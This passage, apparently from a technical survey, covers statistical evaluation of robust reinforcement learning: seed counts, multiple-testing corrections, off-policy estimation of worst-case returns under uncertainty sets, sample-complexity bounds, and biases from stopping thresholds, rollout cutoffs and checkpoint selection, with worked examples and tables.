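Estimating the standard deviation from a small pilot tends to make the main experiment too small. Estimates from five runs are about 6% too low on average, and can easily be 40% too low. In one of Colas and colleagues' examples, a 40% underestimate would lead the tester to choose 7 seeds instead of 17. They therefore advise using at least 20 runs in the pilot and more seeds in the main experiment than the calculation gives.

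If two methods have normally distributed scores with equal spread, the number of seeds determines how small a difference between them a test can detect. Both columns on the right are in units of the standard deviation across seeds.

| Seeds per method | 95% interval for one mean | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | ±1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | ±0.72 | 1.3 |
| 30 | ±0.37 | 0.74 |
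| 100 | ±0.20 | 0.40 |

### Are 5, 30 or 100 seeds enough?

Patterson and colleagues say that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few when the distribution is heavily skewed. In their example, about 5% of DQN training runs on a task called PuddleWorld end in very poor policies, so a sample of ten runs includes no such policy about 60% of the time. The sample they show included none, and four of the intervals they tried missed the true mean. A more cautious interval contained it, but was so wide that detecting a difference from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

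They found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case, and 30 were enough for the mean. Those numbers seem optimistic. At a 5% failure rate, 36% of 20-run samples and 21% of 30-run samples would contain no failures, and no formula can account for failures missing from the data.

Some researchers use the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores, to get steadier results from few runs. Patterson and colleagues object that this would hide DQN's occasional catastrophic failures, and the objection is even stronger for robustness claims. It is worse to report only the best seeds or pick the best checkpoint.

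The largest test of seed counts comes from Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They ran eight algorithms on 14 classic tasks, about 334,000 times per algorithm-task pair, and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 datasets of each size, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per pair, and checked how often bootstrap intervals for the algorithms' overall scores missed the true values. They concluded that the intervals are unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds per pair. (The text gives this figure for equal weights on all tasks, but the plot's caption gives 50.) Even at 100 seeds, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more.

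Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, so 100 is not a minimum for every comparison of two methods. In a simpler test, Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups. With five seeds per group, the bootstrap gave a false positive about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 seeds and prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances. Patterson and colleagues use the bootstrap by default, but recommend checking whether the scores are close enough to normal for a t-test. With five or ten seeds, the t-test is the safer choice, provided that neither method has rare but severe failures.

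### What fewer seeds can support

Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that running enough seeds for reliable results often requires a prohibitive amount of computation. They estimate that it takes at least 20 to 50 times more than running the usual one to five seeds. In RRLS, training two methods with 237 seeds each would take about 2.4 billion simulation steps for HumanoidStandup alone.

The compute needed for 100 seeds depends on how many methods and tasks are compared. Chen and colleagues report that training SAC on Walker takes 1.6 hours on an H100 GPU, so 100 seeds would take 160 GPU-hours. If every run took that long, testing 20 methods on six tasks each would take 19,200 GPU-hours with 100 seeds, compared with 960 with five. A lab may therefore have enough compute to compare two methods using 100 seeds, but not to rank all 20 that way.

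Jordan and colleagues recommend weaker claims when there are few seeds, treating benchmark results as examples of what can happen rather than as evidence for a ranking. They also recommend narrower experiments on how an algorithm works. For example, they suggest that a researcher who can do only one training run pause it, briefly try different exploration methods from the same point, and measure what changes.

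A small number of seeds can be enough to establish a large difference between methods. If all five policies from one method score higher than all five from another, a two-sided rank test gives a p-value of 0.8%. With three seeds per method, the lowest possible p-value is 10%, so the test can't reach the 5% level. Even so, a single bad policy is enough to prove that a method sometimes produces bad policies.

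### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Recent robust reinforcement learning papers mostly use fewer seeds than this guidance suggests. Chen and colleagues use five in the main part of RobustRLlib, and Herremans and colleagues (2026) use five in their robustness tests. The earlier work on M2TD3 and RRLS used ten. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which isn't specifically about robustness, used 30. Gu and colleagues leave the detailed experimental settings of Robust-Gymnasium, which readers need to interpret the curves, to an appendix. This is a small sample, but it shows no move toward 100 seeds.

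Chen and colleagues use only three seeds for their humanoid and drawer-opening tasks, with 128 episodes per condition. They correctly average the episodes within each seed before computing the mean and standard deviation across seeds, and they clearly label what they report. But three scores are too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the reported one.

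### Comparisons over many models and tasks

A test at the 5% level finds a difference between two equal methods once in 20 tries on average, so large benchmarks can produce many false findings. Each method in the main part of RobustRLlib is tested on 110 perturbed configurations. Comparing each of the 14 robust methods with its standard counterpart on every configuration would take 1,540 tests. If none of the robust methods differed from their counterparts, about 77 of those tests would still be significant.

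Colas and colleagues and Patterson and colleagues both describe the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the five RRLS tasks, the level drops from 5% to 1%, and the number of seeds needed on HumanoidStandup rises from 237 to about 353. For 1,540 tests, the required number of seeds is roughly triple the uncorrected number. With five seeds per method, a rank test can't reach significance after correction for more than six tests, because its p-value is never below 0.8%.

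Counting the configurations a method wins does not replace such a test. On Hopper, for example, the same five policies run in all 24 configurations, so one unusually good training run can raise the method's average in most of them. Winning 20 of these configurations is therefore much weaker evidence than winning 20 independent trials.

A tester can avoid most of these tests by choosing the main comparison in advance. If each policy gets one worst-case score per task, the comparison needs a correction for the number of tasks but not for the number of models. Patterson and colleagues also suggest comparing fewer algorithms. The tester can still look through the other configurations for surprising differences, then train new seeds to check whether they recur.

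## Can the worst case be estimated from data gathered under the nominal dynamics?

The searches and tests described so far run the policy in perturbed models, which isn't always possible. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that wants to evaluate a treatment policy but has only another hospital's patient records. All the data then come from the nominal model, and the tester must estimate from them how the policy would perform under other models.

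Data from the nominal dynamics can be used to estimate the worst case if the tester defines the uncertainty set relative to the nominal model, for example as a ball around it. For a given policy and reward, the worst-case return then depends only on the nominal model and the radius, so estimating the nominal model is enough. The data can come from a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the tester chooses. They can also come from logs of another policy, but these may contain few examples of the states and actions that matter.

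### The plug-in method

The simplest approach puts an estimate in place of the unknown nominal model. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, use it to find good policies. To test a fixed policy, the steps are:

1. Draw $n$ next states for each state and each action the policy takes there.
2. Estimate each transition probability by its observed frequency, $\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = N(s,a,s')/n$.
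3. Place the uncertainty set around $\hat P$, with the chosen distance and radius.
4. Run robust value iteration for the policy on this set.

For the fast machine under low wear, with a total variation ball of radius 0.2, the true worst-case return is 5.78. Suppose a tester sees 13 breakdowns in 100 steps of a working machine and 46 successes in 100 repair attempts. The adversary can then raise the breaking probability from 0.13 to 0.33 and lower the repair probability from 0.46 to 0.26, which gives an estimate of 5.29. The standard error is about 0.4 with samples of this size and about 0.04 with samples 100 times as large.

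### Two reasons for having a radius

The set around the estimate can cover either estimation error or a real change in the dynamics. In the first case, the policy will run under the nominal dynamics, and the tester is unsure only about what they are. In the second, the policy will run under dynamics that differ from those that produced the data.

*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) builds a set of the first kind from a single logged trajectory. The set contains every model whose relative entropy (a measure similar to KL divergence) from the observed transition frequencies is at most $\rho$. The estimate is the policy's lowest long-run average reward over this set. The chance that it exceeds the true value falls roughly as $e^{-\rho T}$ for a trajectory of $T$ steps, and for any less cautious estimator, the chance of overestimating falls more slowly.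 The set isn't rectangular, so computing the estimate exactly is NP-hard in general.

A radius for estimation error should shrink as data accumulate, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for total variation, but a radius for real changes in the dynamics shouldn't. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that the number of observations can't determine a radius meant for seasonal shifts, supply disruptions or the gap between a simulator and reality.

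A tester who faces both problems can handle them separately, by setting the radius to cover the change in dynamics and then putting a confidence bound on the resulting estimate. In the machine example, the estimate of 5.29 has a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 4.6. More data would bring this bound closer to 5.78 but would not change the radius of 0.2.

### Limiting changes by a factor

Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, limit how much each transition probability can change as a ratio. If $P$ is the nominal model, the set contains every model $U$ with

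$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{U(s' \mid s,a)}{P(s' \mid s,a)} \le \Lambda$$

With $\Lambda = 1$ the dynamics can't change, and with $\Lambda = 2$ each probability can at most double or halve. For continuous states, the same limits apply to probability densities. The adversary can't add transitions that never happen under the nominal model or remove any that do. The uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation applies.

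The worst average over the next states has a simple form. Every next state must keep at least $1/\Lambda$ of its nominal probability, and this part contributes $1/\Lambda$ times the ordinary mean. The adversary places the remaining probability, $1 - 1/\Lambda$, on the lowest values. It can add at most $\Lambda - 1/\Lambda$ times the nominal probability to any state, so it fills up the lowest share $\tau$ of outcomes, where

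$$\tau\left(\Lambda - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{\Lambda}, \quad\text{so}\quad \tau = \frac{1}{1+\Lambda}$$

The worst average is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\,(\text{mean}) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\Lambda}\right)(\text{mean of the lowest } \tau \text{ share})$$

Suppose the next state has value 0, 5 or 10 with equal probability. The mean is 5 and the mean of the lowest third is 0. With $\Lambda = 2$, the worst-case mean is halfway between them, at 2.5. The adversary achieves it by giving the values 0, 5 and 10 probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

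Both means are properties of the nominal distribution, so nominal samples are enough to estimate them. But small samples often miss the worst outcomes. In this example, applying the formula to three sampled next states gives 3.33 on average instead of 2.5, and 30 samples still give about 2.8. The estimate is therefore biased upward, unlike the lowest observed score over many models, which tends to be too low.

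### Estimating the worst case from logs

A tester working from logs also has to account for the states the policy would visit. Bennett and colleagues note that this is a problem even if the tested policy produced the logs. A robot that rarely falls under nominal dynamics leaves few records of getting up, but it may spend much of its time on the ground in the worst-case model.

Their method learns three functions from the logs. The first is the worst-case value $q(s,a)$ of taking an action and then following the policy. The second is the threshold $\beta(s,a)$ below which a next state belongs to the lowest share. The third is a weight $w(s,a)$, which is how often the policy would visit a state and action in the worst-case model, relative to how often they occur in the logs. The estimate then takes three steps:

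1. Use $q$ at the starting states to get a first estimate.
2. For each logged transition not used for learning, compute the reward plus the discounted worst-case next value, minus $q(s,a)$. If $q$ and $\beta$ are correct, these differences average zero.
3. Weight the differences by $w$, average them, and add the result to the first estimate.

Bennett and colleagues call the target of this estimate **sharp**, meaning it is the tightest bound on the return that nominal transitions allow for the chosen $\Lambda$. Some earlier methods gave looser bounds when there were more than two actions. The estimator is **orthogonal**, meaning small errors in the three learned functions affect it only through their squares and products. For example, with 10,000 transitions, the functions might have errors of around 0.1, which would add only about 0.01 to the error of the estimate, up to constant factors.

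If the errors in the estimated functions shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the estimate's error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and becomes approximately normal. The tester can then subtract 1.64 standard errors from the estimate to get a 95% lower bound that accounts for both the allowed change in dynamics and the limited data. No other estimator in a broad class has a smaller variance in large samples.

The estimate can also remain a valid lower bound when some of the functions are wrong. The lowest-share mean is the largest value, over all thresholds $b$, of

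$$b + (1+\Lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min(0,\, X - b)\right]$$

where $X$ is the value of the next state. A wrong threshold can therefore only lower the result. In the example with values 0, 5 and 10, a threshold of 8 gives −3 instead of 0. If $q$ is correct, errors in $\beta$ and $w$ make the bound looser but not invalid, apart from sampling error. An arbitrary error in $q$ has no such guarantee.

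### Results in two simulated tasks

Bennett and colleagues first tested the method on a control task whose state is a single number, where they could compute the true worst-case model. They used 20,000 transitions logged under a different policy and repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the mean squared errors, in thousandths, of estimates from $q$ alone, the weights alone, and the combined method. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

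| $\Lambda$ | Values only | Weights only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 2.7 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 8.7 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 52.6 | 5.7 |

The combined method has the lowest error in every row. Its advantage over $q$ alone is large at $\Lambda = 1$, but for larger $\Lambda$, where the dynamics can change, its error is only 9% to 20% lower, a smaller difference than the spread between repetitions. A typical error at $\Lambda = 4$ is about 0.09, much larger than at $\Lambda = 1$.

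The experiments also included a step that the theory doesn't cover. Poorly fitted functions tend to make the estimate too low, so Bennett and colleagues fitted the functions five times on each dataset and reported the 80th percentile of the resulting estimates. This makes the estimates higher, and possibly more accurate, but it weakens the case for treating them as lower bounds.

The second task was sepsis treatment, in a simulator fitted to intensive-care records. The reward is 0 if the patient dies, 1 if the patient recovers and 0.5 while treatment continues. With unchanged dynamics, the policy's true value was 0.532. The combined method's median estimate was also 0.532, compared with 0.546 from $q$ alone and 0.386 from the weights alone.

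The combined estimate fell to 0.515 at $\Lambda = 2$ and 0.338 at $\Lambda = 4$, but the true worst cases are unknown, so these figures are hard to check. The estimate from the weights alone rose from 0.386 to 0.534 between $\Lambda = 1$ and $\Lambda = 2$. The increase must be an error, because a larger set can't have a higher worst case.

### How much data does policy evaluation take?

For a fixed policy, if the plug-in method's sampled one-step calculation is off by at most $e$ when applied to the true worst-case values, its final values are off by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, because discounting shrinks the error carried over from each later step. Yang and colleagues use a more general version of this bound.

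For the set of Bennett and colleagues, combining this with a standard bound on the gap between observed and true distributions (the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality) gives a sufficient sample size. With rewards between 0 and 1, $S$ states and a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ if the number of samples per state is

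$$n \ge \frac{\gamma^2 \Lambda^2}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}\,\ln\frac{2S}{\delta}$$

Halving the error takes four times as much data, and so does doubling $\Lambda$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the data needed by about 12,000. The number of states $S$ has little effect on $n$, but the total amount of data is $S$ times $n$.

The formula is very conservative. For the fast machine with $\Lambda = 2$, an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence, it requires about 284,000 samples per state, compared with about 770 for a normal approximation based on the machine's own probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that this kind of approximation is correct in large samples for any fixed policy, with (s,a)-rectangular sets based on total variation, KL divergence or chi-square distance (a weighted sum of squared differences). They also give the variance, so a tester can compute a confidence interval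 from the data.

Estimating the worst case over a larger uncertainty set can even take less data. Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the sample size from a two-state example with one action, where the only task is to estimate the return. For total variation, this bound starts to fall once the radius exceeds roughly $1-\gamma$, because the adversary drives the process out of the good state sooner and the return depends less on the exact probability of staying there.

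With continuous states, the tester can't estimate a separate row of probabilities for each state. Li and colleagues (May 2026) consider sets in which the adversary mixes $K$ known models at every state, such as low, normal and peak demand in a warehouse. They prove that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to evaluate a policy, a bound that doesn't depend on the number of states and grows only logarithmically with $K$. But the tester must sample from all $K$ models, so nominal data alone aren't enough.

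The method also approximates values as weighted sums of chosen features, which limits the accuracy it can guarantee. Its error bound is at least $8/(1-\gamma)$ times the approximation error. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an approximation error of 0.01, the bound is at least 0.8, for values that range from 0 to 10.

### Theorems about finding the best policy

Most published sample sizes answer a different question, which is how much data it takes to find a policy whose worst-case return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For total variation sets with $A$ actions, Panaganti and Kalathil need a total of about

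$$\frac{S^2 A}{(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Later work removed one factor of $S$ and reduced the dependence on the discount factor.

Some of these results also apply to evaluation. Yang and colleagues prove theirs by bounding the evaluation error of every candidate policy at once. The bound therefore holds even if the tester picks a policy after seeing the data, but it requires more data than evaluating a policy fixed in advance. The sample size they require also goes to infinity as the radius approaches zero. This is a flaw of the proof technique, because for a tiny radius the worst case is almost the same as the nominal return, which the tester can estimate instead.

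### Why rare transitions matter for KL sets

Bounds for KL sets often contain the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, because a KL adversary can make a rare event many times more likely. Suppose a robot falls in 0.1% of transitions. With a KL radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise this to about 3.7%. But a sample of 500 transitions has about a 61% chance of containing no falls, in which case the plug-in method treats falls as impossible. If the sample contains one fall, the estimated worst-case rate is about 4.6%. If the adversary could increase each transition probability by at most a factor of $\Lambda = 2$, it could only raise the true rate to 0.2%.

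The formula for the KL worst case contains the logarithm of an average. If that average is small, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in its logarithm. Yang and colleagues attribute the factor of $1/p^2$ in their sample size to this. Panaganti and Kalathil's bound avoids $p$ but contains a factor that grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

A November 2026 result gives a much more detailed picture. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, study the problem of finding the best policy with a generative model. For a radius $\rho$ of at most 1, they need a total of about

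$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left(\min\left\{e^{2\rho/p},\; 1+\frac{2\sqrt{\rho}}{p},\; \frac{2}{p}\right\} + \frac{\sqrt{\rho}}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

samples. If $\rho$ is smaller than both $p$ and $(1-\gamma)^2$, the bracket is roughly constant, and the problem takes about as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $p = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the bracket is about 640, almost all of it due to the rare transition.

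Wang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of $1/p$ over a wide range of radii. But once the radius reaches $\ln(1/p)$, or about 6.9 for $p = 0.001$, the adversary can always send the process to the worst next state that is possible under the nominal dynamics. The exact probabilities then no longer matter, so the learner only has to see each possible next state once, which takes about $SA/p$ samples regardless of the required accuracy.

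### Why more data can't justify the radius

All these sample sizes are for a given radius. Nominal data can't show whether that radius is large enough, because the data would look the same whatever dynamics the policy is later run under.

In the machine example, the choice of $\Lambda$ determines which policy has the higher worst-case return. At $\Lambda = 2$, the worst-case return is 6.44 for the fast policy and 6.27 for the slow one. At $\Lambda = 3$, it is 4.81 for the fast policy and 5.19 for the slow one. The ranking changes at about $\Lambda = 2.23$. High wear triples the fast machine's breaking probability, so the set includes high wear only if $\Lambda$ is at least 3.

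Knowing the size of the physical change doesn't always determine the radius either. Li and colleagues illustrate this in their paper on continuous states with customer demand that follows a Poisson distribution. If average demand rises from 0.1 to 1.1 orders a day, the KL divergence is about 1.6, but the same increase from 100 to 101 gives a divergence of about 0.005.

Bennett and colleagues leave open whether $\Lambda = 4$ is a reasonable value for sepsis treatment. Answering that would take evidence from outside the nominal data, such as records that show how much transition probabilities differ between hospitals. Even a few observations of the changed system can show that a radius is too small, but they can't rule out a larger change later. Without such evidence, a tester can report the worst-case return for a range of $\Lambda$ and the value at which the ranking changes.

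## Do stopping thresholds in computation, rollouts and training bias the comparison?

Comparing two policies relies on calculations, simulated episodes and training runs that must all be stopped at some point. Even with the same stopping threshold, the resulting errors can differ between the policies, sometimes by more than the gap the tester wants to measure.

### Stopping an iterative evaluation

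Value iteration usually stops when no state's value changes by more than a tolerance $\tau$ in one sweep. Each later sweep changes the values by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, so the changes still to come add up to at most

$$\gamma\tau + \gamma^2\tau + \dots = \frac{\gamma\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\tau = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error can be as large as 0.99, which is 99 times the tolerance. Grand-Clément's form of the rule guarantees an error of at most $\epsilon$ by stopping when the next sweep would change the values by at most $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$. An error of at most 0.01 therefore requires a tolerance of 0.0001. Grand-Clément states this for ordinary value iteration, but it also holds for robust value iteration, because its sweeps shrink differences in the same way.

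The error can come close to the bound. Suppose policy A earns 1 at every step, so its true return is 100. Starting from zero with $\tau = 0.01$, the calculation stops after 460 sweeps at 99.02.

The stopping rule must check every state. Suppose policy B earns nothing for 100 steps and then 3 per step, for a true return of about 109.8. The estimated value of B's starting state stays at zero for the first 100 sweeps, so a rule that checks only that state would stop evaluation immediately, with an estimated return of 0.

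The direction of the error depends on the starting values. If rewards are never negative and all values start at zero, each sweep raises the values or leaves them unchanged, so the result is never too high. Some testers might instead save sweeps by starting a robust evaluation from the policy's values under the nominal model. The adversary can then only lower those values or leave them unchanged, so the result is never too low.

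In the rectangular set around the two workshops, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the worst-case return was 5.78 for the fast policy and 6.43 for the slow one. With a tolerance of 0.1, starting the calculation from zero gives 4.95 for the fast policy and 5.62 for the slow one. The slow policy still correctly ranks first because the two errors are nearly equal. But if only the fast policy's calculation starts from its nominal values, it gives 6.66 and the ranking reverses.

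### Stopping the search for the worst model

Robust evaluation also searches for the worst transition probabilities. A search that tries allowed models and stops too soon overestimates the worst-case return. By the earlier bound for one-step errors, minimums that are 0.01 too high can make the final values up to 1 too high when $\gamma = 0.99$. Value iteration started from zero errs in the opposite direction, so the total error can be positive or negative.

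Stopping a search early can also make the worst case look too low. *Robust Markov Decision Processes without Model Estimation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the dual form of the one-step problem, which replaces the minimum over models with a maximum, as in the earlier search over $\lambda$ for a KL ball. Every trial value therefore gives a lower bound. In the earlier three-state example, a dual search that stops at $\lambda = 5$ gives 5.90 instead of 6.19, while a search over probabilities that stops halfway between the nominal and the worst ones gives about 6.7. Running both searches gives a lower and an upper bound, but using a different search for each policy would favor the one evaluated with the search over probabilities.

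In double-loop robust policy gradient, a training method from *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022), an inner loop runs before each policy update until it finds a transition model whose return is within $\epsilon_t$ of the current policy's worst case. The tolerance $\epsilon_t$ for each update is at most $\gamma$ times the previous one. According to the paper, errors in the inner loop could keep the outer loop from converging.

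The method returns the policy with the best estimated worst-case performance from the whole run. Because the tolerance is loosest at the start, early estimates can overstate this performance the most, which may bias the choice toward an early policy. Rescoring all the candidates at the tightest tolerance would remove this advantage.

*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) compares a fixed inner tolerance of $10^{-6}$ with a shrinking one on randomly generated problems with $\gamma = 0.95$. With 30 states and an (s,a)-rectangular set, the shrinking tolerance cut the average runtime from 3,939 to 458 seconds. The comparison doesn't cover the final worst-case return, so it doesn't measure bias. Runs ended when the estimated worst case changed by at most $10^{-5}$ or after 20,000 seconds. If the inner tolerance starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% per update, it is still about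 0.006 after 100 updates, roughly 600 times the $10^{-5}$ threshold.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) provides more direct evidence by varying the number of inner steps in BARPO, an adversarial training method. The table shows the worst-case returns.

| Task | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,240 | 1,049 | 1,194 |
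| Walker2d | 4,140 | 3,536 | 3,913 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,453 | 3,845 | 3,972 |
| Ant | 4,171 | 4,333 | 4,303 |

The paper concludes that BARPO isn't sensitive to this setting. The results show no consistent trend, but the return on HalfCheetah rises by 15% between 10 and 20 steps. In a similar test of step sizes, the return on Walker2d falls by 26% between the second and third settings. The tables don't report the spread between training runs, so these differences could be noise, but they are large enough that they could still decide a close comparison.

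The final evaluation can also depend on a stopping threshold. In *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2024) compare the double-loop method with one that alternates single updates of the policy and the model. They score every policy with a gradient search for the worst model, which stops when the relative change between steps falls below 0.01% or after 200 steps. If each improvement is 1% smaller than the one before, a search that stops at a change of 0.01% is still about 1% from the value it would converge to. Lin and colleagues didn't vary the threshold, so this error is calculated rather than measured. The same search scores both methods, so the errors cancel if it converges equally fast for their policies, but that isn't guaranteed.

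### Cutting rollouts short

Simulated episodes need a cutoff if the task has no natural end. If rewards are between 0 and $r_{\max}$, stopping after $H$ steps lowers the expected return by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^H r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The return lost by stopping at step $H$ is exactly $\gamma^H$ times the expected value of the state the policy has reached by then. If two policies have the same expected value at that point, the losses cancel in the comparison. If rewards are negative, as in tasks that penalize each step, the cutoff makes the return look too high instead.

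Policies A and B have very different prospects at the cutoff. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their estimated returns are:

| Cutoff | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 86.6 | 69.6 |
| 300 steps | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| 800 steps | 99.97 | 109.7 |
| None | 100 | 109.8 |

Cutting episodes off at 200 steps lowers A's score by 13.4 points and B's by 40.2, so A scores 17 points higher even though B is the better policy. Running more episodes would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

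The machine example is less sensitive to the cutoff. Under high wear with $\gamma = 0.9$, stopping at 20 steps lowers each policy's return by about 0.8, more than the true gap of 0.17 between them. The slow policy still leads, by 0.12, because both policies earn similar rewards in the long run. Stopping at eight steps would put the fast policy slightly ahead.

Perturbed dynamics can change how much the cutoff matters. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which takes 150 steps normally and 250 with a heavy load. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true returns are 0.22 and 0.08. If rollouts stop at 200 steps, the loaded robot scores 0, the same as if it never reached the goal. A search for the worst model using these scores will tend to select models that delay the reward until just past the cutoff.

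To remove the error without running very long episodes, the tester can treat $1-\gamma$ as the chance of ending after each step, as in the first section, and add up the rewards without discounting. The total is correct on average but noisy. For policy A, the totals have a standard deviation of 99.5, so a standard error of 0.5 would take about 40,000 episodes, whereas a single episode of 800 steps gives A's return to within 0.04. The tester can also add a critic's estimate of the remaining return at the cutoff, but a critic trained only under the nominal model will probably overestimate that return under harmful dynamics.

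### Time limits and falls

A robot that falls may have no more rewards to earn, but one that is still walking at the time limit would earn more if it continued. Suppose both robots earn 1 per step until step 200, when one falls and the other reaches the time limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, both score 86.6. This score is correct for the robot that fell, but the other would have scored 100 if it had kept walking indefinitely.

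This difference can make a policy look more robust than it is. Suppose a robot never falls under the nominal dynamics but always falls after 150 steps on a slippery floor. Its true return drops from 100 to 77.9. A 200-step time limit lowers the measured nominal return to 86.6 but doesn't change the slippery-floor return, so the measured drop is 8.7 instead of 22.1.

A critic also has to treat time limits and falls differently. Recording a time limit as a fall trains it to assign no future value to a healthy state. The opposite error adds future rewards that the robot will never receive. This inflates value estimates most for perturbed models, where falls are more common.

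The cart-pole results in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* show how a time limit can hide differences in undiscounted scores. In this task, a policy keeps a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps. Under the nominal dynamics, an ordinary policy and a robust one both reach the limit every time, so the test can't distinguish them. Under the strongest perturbation, the ordinary policy lasts 356 steps on average and never more than 1,310, so the limit doesn't affect its average. The robust policy averages 7,121 steps, but 48.5% of its episodes reach the limit. If the pole is equally likely to fall at every step, the robust policy would average about 13,800 steps without a limit. Under the same assumption, 48.5% of episodes would reach 10,000 steps, which matches the data.

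Patterson and colleagues say that whether to end episodes artificially should depend on the purpose of the experiment. If the real task lasts 200 steps, a limit of 200 is part of the problem and causes no error, though the policy may need to know how much time is left.

### When training ends

A comparison of training methods depends on when each run stops. If a run ends as soon as its policy's measured return reaches a target, a lucky evaluation can end it early, much as repeated significance tests can end a series of trials early. Suppose a policy's true return is stuck at 95 and the target is 100. Over ten independent evaluations, the policy has an 82% chance of reaching the target at least once if each evaluation has a standard error of 5, but a 6% chance if the standard error is 2, so the noisier method appears to learn faster.

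Other runs end when the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters becomes small. Two policies can have equal gradients even if one is much closer to the best policy than the other. Suppose a policy chooses between actions worth 1 and 0, and takes the better one with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. It is 0.0099 at both $p = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, so a tolerance of 0.01 would stop training whether the policy is nearly perfect or nearly useless. A tolerance on the size of the update can also stop training while the gradient is still large, because a smaller learning rate makes every update smaller.

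For ordinary Markov decision processes, a known theorem limits the distance from the best return to

$$\frac{G}{(1-\gamma)\min_s \mu(s)}$$

where $G$ is a measure based on the gradient and $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $G = 0.001$, the limit is 0.1 if every state has a starting probability of at least 0.1. If one state has a starting probability of only 0.001, the limit is 10, which is useless when returns range from 0 to 10. The same tolerance can therefore guarantee very different accuracy on two tasks.

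Even this guarantee can fail for worst-case returns. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) challenges earlier attempts to extend it to robust problems, and points out that a small gradient measure doesn't by itself imply that a policy is nearly optimal in such problems. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that the guarantee can still hold under further assumptions, such as a unique worst model.

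Many studies give every method a fixed budget instead of testing for convergence. The result then depends on the budget's unit, such as episodes or steps. Patterson and colleagues describe one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that finishes its first in 100. After one episode each, the first agent may look like a much faster learner because it has had about 100 times as much experience. With an equal number of steps, the difference might be small.

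Lin and colleagues give both methods the same total number of policy and model updates, either 500 or 1,000 in their experiments on random problems. The double-loop method may use 200 model updates before each policy update, so 1,000 updates could include as few as four policy updates. The single-loop method converged faster in all eight tasks, but a looser inner tolerance would have allowed the double-loop method more policy updates. In another experiment, they ran the double-loop method for 15,000 updates and timed how long the single-loop method took to reach the same value. This measures speed but doesn't show which method would eventually produce the better policy.

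Theory suggests that the gap left by a fixed budget can close slowly. In *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (Guha, 2023), a policy player and an environment player take turns, and the bound on the gap from the best worst-case return shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The bound applies to the average return of all the policies from the run under one common model. It doesn't cover the last policy alone, which researchers often test.

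### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers often save checkpoints of a policy at regular intervals and report the best one. If they choose it by its test score, they also select for luck. If 20 checkpoints all have a true return of 100, and their scores are independent with a standard error of 5, the best score is 109.3 on average.

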